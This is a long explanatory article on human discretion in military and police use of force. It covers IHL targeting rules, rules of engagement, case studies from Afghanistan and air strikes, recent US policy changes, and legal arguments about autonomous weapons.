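# Human Discretion in the Use of Force

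## What discretion in the use of force is

Human discretion in the use of force is the authority of a soldier, commander or police officer to choose among lawful courses of action, including holding fire, after considering the particular case. In war, the main legal limits on that authority come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties fight an armed conflict. IHL forbids many attacks but almost never requires one. An enemy soldier or an ammunition depot is a lawful target, so a commander may attack it or leave it alone. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, describe the regulation of warfare as a set of permissions, not obligations, to use force against legitimate targets.

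The subject has mattered more in practice since 2013, when governments began discussing at the United Nations whether to ban or regulate weapons that select their own targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) links part of the disagreement in those talks to two readings of international humanitarian law (IHL). Under the first, IHL limits only the effects of an attack, so an army may use any mix of people and machines that keeps those effects lawful. Under the second, IHL also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. Choosing between these readings is hard without knowing which evaluations are meant, and people use "discretion" for several quite different ones.

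### Three things that people call discretion

A patrol that sees a man digging beside a road at night has to work out whether he is burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch. This is a question of fact, and it has an answer even if the soldiers can't discover it.

Suppose he is burying a bomb, a family is asleep in a house twenty metres away, and the patrol can call in an air strike. Judging whether the likely harm to the family would be "excessive", the treaty's word, differs from establishing what he is doing, because somebody has to interpret an open standard and decide what it requires here.

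In a version of the case without the house and the family, the man is a fighter and the law allows the patrol to kill him. The soldiers may still shout a warning, try to capture him, follow him home, or wait until he leaves and dig up the bomb. IHL has no rule about which of these to prefer. Of the three decisions, only this one is strictly a choice among lawful courses of action. The other two are judgments on which such a choice depends, though people ordinarily call all three "discretion".

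In *The Model of Rules*, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguished weak and strong senses of discretion while arguing against the theory that judges are free to make new law wherever the existing rules give no clear answer. He used the example of a sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, because the order binds him but he must judge what counts as experience. If the lieutenant tells him to pick any five men, he has discretion in the strong sense, because nothing in the order controls his choice. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a further weak sense, finality, in which nobody may overturn the decision. A baseball umpire's ruling that the runner beat the ball is final in this way, even though the umpire had a standard to apply and may have applied it badly.

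In these terms, a commander who decides whether harm is "excessive" has weak discretion, because there is a standard he can misapply and a court can later hold that he did. Judging an uncertain fact involves even weaker discretion, because a belief about the digging man is either true or false, although the law may excuse a false one. The decision to spare a lawful target is strong discretion, because IHL contains no standard that the decision could fail to meet.

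Dworkin added two qualifications that also apply to the use of force. First, a person with strong discretion still needs reasons for what he does. A sergeant who picks five men out of spite has disobeyed nobody, but we can still call the choice malicious or stupid. Second, discretion is always relative to some authority. A soldier may be free to shoot or not under IHL but not under his orders, which often forbid what the law allows. People who claim that soldiers "have discretion" or "have none" often don't say whose rules they mean.

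### The targeting rules and the room they leave

The rules on targeting are mainly in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States has not ratified it. However, according to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), customary law contains parallel rules, which apply both to wars between states and to conflicts within a single state.

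Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 adds that civilians must never be the object of attack, although they lose this protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. The parties have no choice about the prohibition itself. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) refused to read even an exception for military necessity into Article 51.

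Soldiers exercise discretion in deciding who is a civilian. The Galić judges held that this depends on the evidence in each case and listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the factors that may count. If doubt remains, the person counts as a civilian, but the judges did not require certainty. An attacker must hold fire when it is not reasonable, in his circumstances and with his information, to believe that the potential target is a combatant. This standard does not specify how much doubt rules out an attack, so two careful soldiers could watch the same drone footage and reach different conclusions.

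Article 52 sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because circumstances change, a bridge can be a military objective one week and a civilian object the next. The ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, which a committee wrote in 2000 after reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, observes that everyone will agree that a munitions factory is a military objective and an empty church is not. Opinions differ on objects with both civilian and military uses, such as communications systems, transport networks and petrochemical plants. Experts also dispute the standard itself. W. Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer whom the committee cites,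 thought it too narrow because it gives little weight to industries that sustain a war economically, such as export industries. The British scholar Françoise Hampson suggested tightening it, perhaps by counting the cumulative effect on civilians of many attacks on infrastructure.

Once an attacker has established that a target is military, the proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 prohibits an attack whose expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This is the most open of the standards because it compares deaths and injuries with a military gain, and the treaty doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. The ICTY committee listed questions that remain even when everyone accepts the principle: how to value each side relative to the other, what to include in each total, over what time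 and area to measure, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians. A commander who orders a strike has answered all of these questions, usually without putting the answers into words.

Precautions, in Article 57, are a set of duties about how to go about an attack. Those who plan or decide on one must

- take constant care to spare civilians;
- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
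- choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive;
- warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- where several targets offer a similar military advantage, select the one that endangers civilians least.

The word "feasible" leaves commanders some discretion. The ICTY committee called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". A commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct his forces to use the technical means they have, but he and the aircrew "must have some range of discretion" over which resources to use and how. In choosing a weapon, he may consider his stocks, likely future needs, the timing of the attack and the risk to his own forces. *Principle of precautions*, from the NATO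 Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), adds that the greater the risk to civilians, the more care the duty requires. Precautions therefore combine two of the things separated above. The standard is binding, but there are often several acceptable ways to meet it, and the commander may choose among them.

There is some dispute about who holds this authority. A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL (2021), said the duty is continuous, usually lasting until the attack and sometimes through it. He said it falls on whoever has both the authority and the practical ability to take a given precaution. Some states declared when they joined the treaty that certain precautions bind only commanders above a particular level, but the speaker found no basis for this in the text. If he is right, a pilot who sees a bus drive onto the bridge has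 his own legal duty, whatever the staff decided that morning.

### How courts review the choice

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, while it shelled the city and its snipers fired on the inhabitants. The ICTY judges who convicted him stated the test that lawyers now usually cite for proportionality. Under that test, an attack is disproportionate if "a reasonably well-informed person", in the attacker's circumstances and making sensible use of the available information, could have expected it to cause excessive civilian casualties.

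The test puts the reviewer in the attacker's position at the time. The ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the tribunal's own summary of the case, stresses that the rule refers to harm "expected" and advantage "anticipated", so the actual result is not decisive. It cites a declaration by Germany that rules out judging by hindsight. Under this test, a commander can be cleared if his careful strike killed people he had no way of knowing about, or convicted even if his attack hit soldiers. When shells struck a crowd at a football match in Dobrinja, a Sarajevo suburb, half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that the attack was clearly expected, at the planning stage, to cause excessive harm to civilians. A commander cannot escape liability by staying ignorant, because he is held to the standard of a reasonable person who uses the information available.

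Three years earlier, the ICTY committee had used a similar standard, the "reasonable military commander". It argued that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably not put the same values on military advantage and civilian injury, and that commanders with different training and national histories would not always agree in close cases. The committee had to choose whose values to apply, and it chose the commander's. It expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that harm was clearly disproportionate. An obvious weakness is that the profession under review sets the standard. The formula in Galić avoids this in its wording, which refers to a well-informed person of no particular profession. The committee's text was also only advice to a prosecutor on whether to investigate, whereas Galić is a judgment after a trial with 171 witnesses.

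Both versions leave the commander some room for judgment. Reviewers ask whether a reasonable person could have done what the commander did, not whether they would have done it themselves, so in a close case more than one answer will pass. The commander is somewhat like Dworkin's umpire, whose ruling is final, except that a bad enough decision can be overturned.

The ICTY judges held that the crime of attacking civilians requires the accused to have acted wilfully, which includes recklessness but not mere negligence. A careless attack can therefore breach Article 57 without being a war crime. A soldier who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. At a later trial, however, doubt favours the accused, because the prosecutor must prove that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant.

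This review concerns only facts and standards. A commander who declines to attack a lawful target does not have to justify that decision under IHL, though his superiors may ask him to explain it.

### The policing standard

Police officers work under a much tighter rule than soldiers. The 1990 United Nations Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms require officers to try non-violent means first as far as possible, and permit intentional lethal use of firearms only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. An officer's permission to kill therefore depends on what the person is about to do, whereas a soldier's depends on what the target is. This is why an army may bomb a barracks full of sleeping enemy infantry, but the police may not shoot a murderer who is asleep in bed.

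In Dworkin's terms, the policing rule turns much of a strong discretion into a weak one. The law largely leaves a soldier facing an enemy fighter to decide whether to kill or try something milder. A police officer making the same choice must meet a standard of necessity, and a court can review the decision.

The two regimes overlap in practice. Soldiers run checkpoints and control crowds, and US rules of engagement allow them to fire in self-defence at a person who shows hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. Human rights law, the source of the policing standard, still applies in wartime. Shany and Shereshevsky explain that lawyers generally let IHL prevail in combat, on the principle that the more specific body of law governs. But they think human rights law might take precedence on problems that the drafters of IHL did not foresee.

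IHL has a few last-resort rules of its own. Under Article 27 of *Additional Protocol I*, a party that recognises an enemy medical aircraft flying over its territory without permission must make all reasonable efforts to order it to land, or take other protective measures, and give it time to comply before attacking. In guidance published in 2009, the ICRC argued for a broader rule that force against a fighter must not exceed what is actually necessary in the circumstances. This would sometimes require soldiers to capture a fighter instead of killing them. Parks and other military lawyers rejected this as a misstatement of the law. If the ICRC is right, soldiers sometimes have a duty to spare a fighter when they seem to have a choice.

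### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on an official definition, but this one is close to those used by Boulanin and colleagues and by Shany and Shereshevsky. Shany and Shereshevsky's standard example is a drone that loiters over a battlefield, uses its software to identify targets and fires a missile at them. People designed the drone and decided to send it to that area, but nobody decides whether to attack each individual target.

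Boulanin and colleagues describe how this differs from an ordinary missile launch. The weapon carries a target profile, a set of technical indicators its sensors and software can recognise, such as the shape of a vehicle. The attack is triggered when something in the surroundings matches the profile. The user can therefore commit to force much earlier than with older weapons, based on assumptions about future circumstances, and may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, where or when. An officer who launches such a drone still exercises discretion, since he could have kept it on the ground. But he has to decide based on a forecast, and if the digging man appears, only the software will detect him.

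A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person who then decides whether to attack. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, runs image recognition on pictures from drones and satellites and marks possible targets on a map for users to examine. Formally, a human still makes every judgment described so far. Shany and Shereshevsky report that critics doubt this is true in practice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The boundary between the two kinds of system is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because the same recognition software could be used in either. The difference is whether a person decides on the attack after the software finds a match, and how much judgment that person exercises.

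### What its defenders say discretion protects

People who want humans to keep this authority often make four claims, which do not all concern the same kind of discretion.

One claim is that a general rule may not fit the particular case. Whoever drafts a rule or a target profile has to work with types of situation, while somebody looking at the actual road may notice that the man has a water pipe next to him. This claim concerns judgment of facts and standards, so one could reply that a better sensor or program might judge just as well.

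Discretion also includes restraint beyond what the law requires. International humanitarian law (IHL) permits attacks but does not require them, so people can spare someone they could lawfully kill. This restraint involves only strong discretion, and perfect compliance with the targeting rules would not replace it.

Discretion is also supposed to check unlawful orders, since an order to shoot prisoners achieves nothing if the soldiers refuse. "Discretion" is a loose word for this, because a soldier who receives a plainly criminal order is legally required to refuse it. The check depends on soldiers who can recognise that an order is criminal and are willing to disobey it.

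The remaining claim is that a person must answer for the decision. As the Galić judges defined it, the crime of attacking civilians depends on what the attacker knew and whether he acted wilfully. A prosecutor can prove neither unless a person made the decision.

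## How soldiers and commanders decide under rules of engagement

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that state when, where and on whose authority troops may use force. They narrow a soldier's choice between shooting and holding fire more than any other orders do. Nearly every modern military issues them. The American rules are the best documented, because the Pentagon has released parts of them and its lawyers discuss them in print.

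Rules of engagement draw on the law, national policy and the needs of the mission, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*. No order may permit what the law forbids, but policy and mission needs can restrict force further. *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994) mentions a rule that required F-111 bomber crews to confirm that all their target-finding systems worked before they bombed a Libyan barracks beside a populated area. The law of war requires care in such an attack but does not specify that check, so someone in the chain of command had turned a general duty into a specific order. Other rules have little to do with the law. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, explains that a government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion, or confine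 troops on a foreign exercise to self-defence.

### From the president to the pocket card

The American chain starts with the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the defence secretary approves and which apply to all US operations abroad. For a particular war, the president and the secretary add policy. A regional headquarters such as Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, then writes rules for its own theatre. Lawyers, planners and often weapons experts draft these rules, but the commander approves and answers for them. The rules go out as a classified annex to an operations order. Each lower headquarters adapts them to its own task, and Martins counted up to nine levels at which this can happen. Soldiers get a pocket card listing what they must, may and must not do, usually without reasons.

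Commanders change the rules through "supplemental measures". According to *Rules of Engagement*, the measures reserved for the president, the secretary and the regional commanders mostly give permission to use a weapon or tactic that the rules otherwise restrict. Lower commanders can only use measures that add restrictions. When no such measure applies, a commander may generally use reasonable force and any weapon or tactic he has without asking first. A captain can therefore reduce his soldiers' discretion but cannot give them more than he received. If he tightens rules that the secretary has approved, he must report this up the chain, which discourages lower commanders from quietly adding restrictions out of caution.

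### What the Standing Rules permit

The Standing Rules separate self-defence from force used to accomplish a mission. Political leaders can limit the use of force for a mission as they like, but they cannot use the rules to take away a unit commander's right to defend his unit, which is also his obligation under the rules. An individual soldier may defend himself too, but his commander can limit this, for example by ordering sentries not to fire without his permission.

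A hostile act or hostile intent triggers self-defence. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or against people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against them. Both definitions also cover force aimed at impeding the mission. Soldiers at any level may judge whether force is imminent from the facts they know at the time. Under the rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", but they do not specify how far ahead it can reach. Troops should, but need not, try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit. Their response may be more intense than the threat, as long as its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what a decisive response requires.

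Mission rules can also allow targeting by status. Once a senior authority declares an armed group hostile, US forces may attack its members without seeing any threat from them, unless they are surrendering or are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through wounds or sickness. The soldier then has to judge who a person is, whereas under targeting by conduct he has to judge what the person is about to do. The man digging beside the road at night could be targeted on either basis. If a patrol recognises him as a member of a declared hostile group, it may shoot him for that reason. If it doesn't know who he is, it must decide whether the digging itself is a threat.

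Some military lawyers think the American rules deal badly with people who are targeted for their conduct. Cherry and Rizzotti (2021), in the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict*, point out that the law governing how wars are fought barely mentions individual self-defence. Under that law, civilians lose their protection by directly participating in hostilities. A gunman leaving a firefight may still be directly participating, but he threatens no one at that moment, so self-defence would not justify shooting him. In 2007 the US-led command in Iraq issued more than 150,000 troops a card that listed only hostile acts and hostile intent as grounds for firing. The two officers accept that a commander may restrict troops this way as policy. They object that soldiers come to mistake the policy for the law, and they fear that troops will hesitate in a future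 war against a strong enemy.

The 2005 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* appears to still be in force. The handbook chapter calls it the most current version. A revision due in 2014 had not appeared by June 2015, and the Military.com article *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still described the 2005 text as the baseline in March 2026. But this is uncertain because the Pentagon marked the document secret and has released only parts of it, so it could have amended classified sections without announcing it.

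### A car approaches a checkpoint

Suppose a car drives towards a checkpoint outside an Afghan town at 60 kilometres an hour. A soldier who first notices it 150 metres away has roughly nine seconds before it reaches them.

By the time a soldier at a checkpoint must decide whether to fire at an approaching car, other people have already made several decisions for him. A commander chose the site and decided where to put the warning signs, wire and barriers, and that layout largely determines how many seconds the soldier has to decide. Higher headquarters may have tightened the rules on warning shots. A sergeant may have passed on a report that morning of a white Toyota carrying explosives.

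A soldier judging an approaching car starts with cues, such as whether it slows at the first sign, whether the driver is alone, and whether the vehicle sits low on its springs. He then uses the guidance on his rules-of-engagement card to decide what to do. Trent Reedy, a novelist who served in Afghanistan with the Iowa National Guard, quotes his card in the Washington Examiner's *Rules of engagement; or, ROE vs. Wait* (2026). Under that card, soldiers faced hostile intent if they judged that the threat, unless stopped now, would hurt them or their unit before they could get help.

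Reedy's card listed four steps: shout, show your weapon, shove, and shoot to kill. Soldiers cannot shove a car, so troops at checkpoints also used flares, lasers and warning shots. A warning gives the driver a chance to stop and gives the soldier new evidence, because a driver who brakes is probably harmless. It can also mislead the soldier, since a frightened driver may accelerate. The card added in capital letters that soldiers could skip steps if time did not allow them all, but Reedy complains that he had no way of knowing how much time he had.

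When the warnings run out, the soldier must decide alone whether to fire at the engine, fire at the driver or wait, because nobody above him can intervene in the last three seconds. An American commander who had worked at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan described cases in which the soldier had followed the rules, but the car turned out to be carrying an innocent family rushing a pregnant woman to a hospital.

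A later legal review would probably clear the soldier in this example. Cherry and Rizzotti analyse almost the same case and conclude that an honest and reasonable mistake about the driver does not violate the law of war. They relied partly on the Pentagon's position at the time that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. The Pentagon revised its manual on the law of war in 2023 and now tells commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A review would still test whether the soldier acted in good faith on the information available, so the revision probably would not change the outcome.

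Soldiers also add informal rules of their own to those on the card. Without orders from any headquarters, Reedy's unit added a fifth S, "smile and wave", to the front of the list. An armed man who waved back had taken his hand off his rifle and was probably harmless, while one who kept staring needed watching. This gave the soldiers an easy way to get information before they had to decide anything.

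### Whether training matters more than the text

Reedy says the Army drilled his unit thoroughly in how to fire but almost not at all in when to fire. Martins had identified that problem in 1994, when he was a major teaching at the Army's law school. He began with two opposite failures. In Beirut in 1983, marine sentries who had received contradictory rules reacted tentatively as a truck bomb approached their barracks, and the explosion killed 241 marines and sailors. In Somalia in 1993, a soldier killed an unarmed, fleeing civilian and later claimed he was firing a warning shot. The court-martial that sentenced him for negligent homicide also faulted his superiors, because nobody had stated the rules clearly to the troops.

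Martins blamed what he called a "legislative" model, in which headquarters drafted rules as if they were statutes, lawyers interpreted them, and prosecutors enforced them after something had gone wrong. He thought this ignored the limits of what people can do under stress. Soldiers under fire follow principles that repeated or powerful experiences have fixed in their minds rather than recalling a text and applying it, so written rules are useful mainly before the shooting starts.

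He proposed a "training model" instead. Every soldier would learn one short, permanent set of rules called RAMP: return fire with aimed fire, anticipate attack, measure the amount of force, and protect with deadly force only human life, and property designated by the commander. Units would practise these rules in scenarios ranging from peacekeeping to war. For a particular operation, headquarters would announce an alert level and add a few changes in a standard format, so that soldiers would not have to learn a new code for each deployment.

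The argument is plausible, and later testimony supports its diagnosis. Several American veterans who deployed between 2003 and 2011 told researchers for the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) that they had received little or no training specifically on hostile intent. But the Beirut and Somalia cases are better evidence that written rules failed than that drills would have worked. The clinic also thinks the wording of the rules is part of the problem. If the Standing Rules don't specify how near in time an "imminent" threat must be, each trainer has to pick an answer, and units will learn different ones.

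If Martins is right about stress, whoever designed the drills exercises much of the discretion at the checkpoint. The soldier still decides whether to fire on the car, but relies on habits that the designer chose months earlier. The drills can include cues for holding fire as well as for shooting.

### Hostile intent and civilian deaths

*When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) compares how American, British, French and German forces understood self-defence in Afghanistan. It draws on the four countries' laws and regulations and about 75 interviews, mostly with soldiers, commanders and military lawyers, but also with United Nations investigators and journalists. One French commander described a shepherd talking on his phone as a convoy leaves its base, clearly reporting its position. The commander said he would not have given the order to shoot, but that many other international forces would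 have seen a legitimate threat and fired.

The armies differed largely because their laws on self-defence differed. The American rules treat self-defence as an inherent right and stretch the meaning of an imminent threat. Most European states derive it from domestic criminal law written for civilians in peacetime, and many of their soldiers held back for fear of prosecution at home. European rules of engagement could also authorise soldiers to respond to hostile intent, but political or tactical restrictions often made that authority unavailable.

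Gaston found problems with both approaches. A British soldier said the narrow approach meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". A human rights investigator reported that armed gangs in the Central African Republic, knowing that French troops had little authority to intervene, would throw pieces of their victims' flesh at the troops. Under the broad approach, forces shot civilians who came too close to convoys, ran from a night raid or dug irrigation ditches. In Helmand, a British journalist saw US soldiers kill a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, because insurgents used such cans to make bombs. The man was unarmed and carried no bomb parts. The soldiers then asked permission to shoot whoever came for the body, but their superiors refused.

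An investigator whom Gaston interviewed called the American use of self-defence and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned found that the vast majority of civilian casualties in Afghanistan happened in self-defence situations. Gaston also reports that these cases were harder to investigate because reviewers deferred to what the soldier said he had perceived. Gaston thinks the language of self-defence lets soldiers fire with fewer constraints than the law of war would impose, whereas Cherry and Rizzotti worry that it makes them hesitate over lawful targets. Both could be true, because a man walking away from a firefight is easier to target as a participant in the fighting, while a man with a jerry can is easier to target as a threat.

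The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic used dozens of interviews and United Nations figures to estimate how many civilians were killed in Afghanistan from 2008 to 2013 in three kinds of operation where troops often have to judge hostile intent. The total was 2,050, about 70 percent of all civilian deaths caused by the government's side. The yearly figures add up to 1,513 deaths from air strikes, 332 from searches and night raids (counted only from 2009), and 205 from incidents at checkpoints and convoys. The yearly total fell from 593 in 2008 to 186 in 2013, which the clinic attributes partly to new directives from senior commanders.

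These numbers are only an upper bound on the problem. They include deaths caused by Afghan forces, and no public source gives the number of deaths that involved a mistaken judgment of hostile intent. Some of the air strikes were planned attacks, which did not require that judgment. The two studies also overlap, because Gaston's first round of interviews came from an earlier project of the same Harvard clinic. Still, military and civilian investigators reached similar conclusions. The clinic wants a narrower definition of "imminent", closer to NATO's, along with better training, leadership and knowledge of local habits.

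### A planned air strike

Air attacks caused most of the deaths in the Harvard count, and decisions about them can be made very differently. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* explains that US Africa Command divides its strikes into deliberate and defensive ones. A deliberate strike goes through several layers of vetting, during which military lawyers review the intelligence.

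Suppose analysts suspect that a house on the edge of a town is a bomb workshop. They first need positive identification, which American rules-of-engagement cards from the Iraq war defined as reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military target. They study drone footage, intercepted calls and informants' reports, and check the address against a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. The analysts have no authority to attack, but they decide whether men carrying sacks of fertiliser look like bomb-makers or farmers, and everyone after them tends to build on that judgment. The commander then decides whether the evidence amounts to reasonable certainty, which the cards did not express as a percentage.

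Planners next estimate collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out a five-level method in a 2009 instruction. At the early levels, planners check whether any civilian building stands within the area the weapon could damage. If one does, they try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse that makes the bomb explode inside the target, or a different angle of attack. They estimate casualties only if a civilian building would still be at risk after these changes. To do this, they multiply the exposed floor area by an assumed density of people at that hour and by a factor for the chance that each person is hurt.

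In an invented example, a neighbouring house has 200 square metres of exposed floor and three people per 100 square metres at night. Applying a factor of 0.25 gives an estimate of 1.5 casualties. If 20 relatives are staying there for a wedding, the same factor gives five. The method also leaves out passers-by nobody knew about and secondary explosions. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* recounts one such explosion in 2015, when Dutch aircraft attacked a car-bomb factory in Iraq and set off a nearby munitions depot, killing at least 70 civilians.

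The estimate of civilian casualties helps determine who may approve a strike. In many operations the rules have set a casualty threshold, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A commander on the spot can approve a strike below it, and anything above goes to a more senior officer or a politician. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of senior Iraqi leaders in 2003, has said that the threshold then was 30 civilian deaths, and that a strike expected to reach it needed the approval of the defence secretary or the president. In 2013 President Obama set a far stricter standard for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, requiring near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured.

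These thresholds are policy, since the law sets no number. A strike expected to kill two civilians may be disproportionate if the target hardly matters, and one expected to kill 40 may be lawful if the target is important enough. The commander therefore has to judge proportionality even when the estimate is well below the limit, though there is a risk that a busy staff will treat the limit as an allowance. A lawyer advises him, but the decision is his. He may also refuse a lawful strike because he would prefer to keep watching the workshop to see who visits it.

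In a planned strike, many more people have the authority to cancel the attack than the few who can approve it. The people watching the target have the last chance to meet the duty to cancel. If children walk into the yard, the pilot, the drone's camera operator or an officer following the video can call off the attack. After release, an operator can sometimes steer a laser-guided bomb into empty ground, though he may have only a few seconds. The crew needs new approval to attack a different house.

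Defensive strikes skip most of this review. When troops under fire call for aircraft, the commander on the ground and the pilot may have only minutes to decide, and they rely on the same ideas of hostile act and hostile intent as the soldier at the checkpoint. Gaston cites a Human Rights Watch study which found that the air strikes with the most civilian casualties in Afghanistan were those that forces had justified as help for troops in contact with the enemy. This suggests that the layers of review reduce harm. However, defensive strikes also happen in the middle of firefights, when civilians are harder to see, which could also explain the higher casualties.

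### What has changed in the United States since September 2025

On 30 September 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told American generals and admirals that the military would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". He promised "maximum lethality" and more authority for those doing the fighting. On 2 March 2026, at a briefing on the war with Iran, he again said there would be no stupid rules of engagement. Neither statement was an order. The department issued a memo on beards alongside the first speech, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth Announces Series of War Department Reforms*, but no replacement for the Standing Rules has become public. The rules for the Iran campaign are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the second remark described a change in them.

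The best-documented change to the rules came before the speech, in early 2025, when President Trump eased the limits on air strikes and raids and widened the range of people US forces could target. CBS News reported the directive, citing unnamed officials, and Hegseth publicly confirmed the story with the word "Correct". In March 2026, Allam reported in ProPublica's *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* that the administration had lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. She relied on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, nearly all anonymous. If they are right, people lower in the chain of command now have more discretion, although the law has not changed.

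One order signed since the speech widens commanders' authority, though in a narrow field. Smith (2026), in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*, reports that guidance Hegseth signed on 8 December 2025 lets commanders of bases in the United States act against drones beyond the fence line. The guidance also classes unauthorised drone flights as a surveillance threat before they reach the base.

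Hegseth has also changed who advises commanders. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that he replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, that teams tracking civilian surroundings were abolished, and that limits on antipersonnel landmines were loosened. In a March 2026 video, he announced further changes to the military's legal offices. Defense One (2026) reported that no formal memo had circulated widely by late that evening.

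The largest cut was to Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, a programme the Pentagon adopted in 2022 that placed specialists in regional headquarters. Hegseth polled senior commanders about it in early 2025, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program*. Nine chose the option that kept the most staff, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth kept only a handful of people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Iranian health officials said it killed more than 165 people, most of them children. Several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably American. No public evidence shows that the staff cuts or looser rules caused the strike, though it is the kind of error Central Command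 had warned about.

Some documents since then have pointed towards restraint. In April 2026 the Joint Staff revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets and added material on reducing civilian harm, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Doctrine guides planning but does not itself authorise anyone to fire. In June Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reminded his commanders of their duty to protect civilians. His spokesman told Breaking Defense that the memo was a general reminder, one of many (*In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). By August ProPublica was reporting that the Pentagon might partly revive the civilian harm programme, but in September the United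 States stayed away from a meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it had helped to found.

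## The view that the law requires a decision in each case

At the checkpoint and in the planned air strike, somebody looks at the particular car or house before anyone fires. No treaty explicitly says that a person must do this, but some lawyers and philosophers think the law still requires it. If they are right, a weapon that picks its own targets is unlawful even if it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) made a detailed legal case for this view in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*.

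They were trying to fill a gap in an earlier argument. The philosopher Peter Asaro claimed in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that nobody can delegate justice to an automated process. For Asaro, the essence of due process is that a person can question a rule, question whether it fits the circumstances, and appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". This is easy to apply in a courtroom, where a defendant can tell the judge that the law was never meant for a case like his, but soldiers don't give the enemy a hearing before they shoot. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016), a summary of the chapter for government experts at the United Nations, Lieblich objects that arguments like Asaro's invoke dignity, justice and due process without explaining why these apply in war. He adds that supporters of such arguments must accept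 more deaths merely because the alternative involves a machine.

### The argument from administrative law

Lieblich and Benvenisti answer that war has become a kind of government. Their argument has five steps:

1. Modern war is an exercise of state power over individuals. The Lieber Code, the Union army's instructions of 1863, treated enemy citizens as part of the enemy, who could expect to suffer the hardships of war. Today most wars set an advanced army against an armed group in a weak state. The civilians there have no government able to protect them, and the attacker is in a position to decide their fate.
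2. Such power carries administrative duties. Administrative law governs how officials decide things about people, such as who gets a licence or a benefit. An army with this kind of power over foreign civilians owes them some of the same care, though not everything a state owes its own citizens.
3. One of these duties is to exercise discretion. An official must consider each decision in light of the purpose of the power and the interests of the people affected. He therefore may not "fetter" himself by settling the answer in advance.
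4. The law of war already contains this duty in the phrase "constant care" in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Lieblich reads the phrase as requiring commanders and their subordinates to exercise discretion from the planning stage until the last moment before someone pulls the trigger.
5. An autonomous weapon binds discretion, because its program fixes in advance how it will respond, and it cannot reflect on whether that response suits the case. An army that deploys one therefore breaches the duty, whatever the results.

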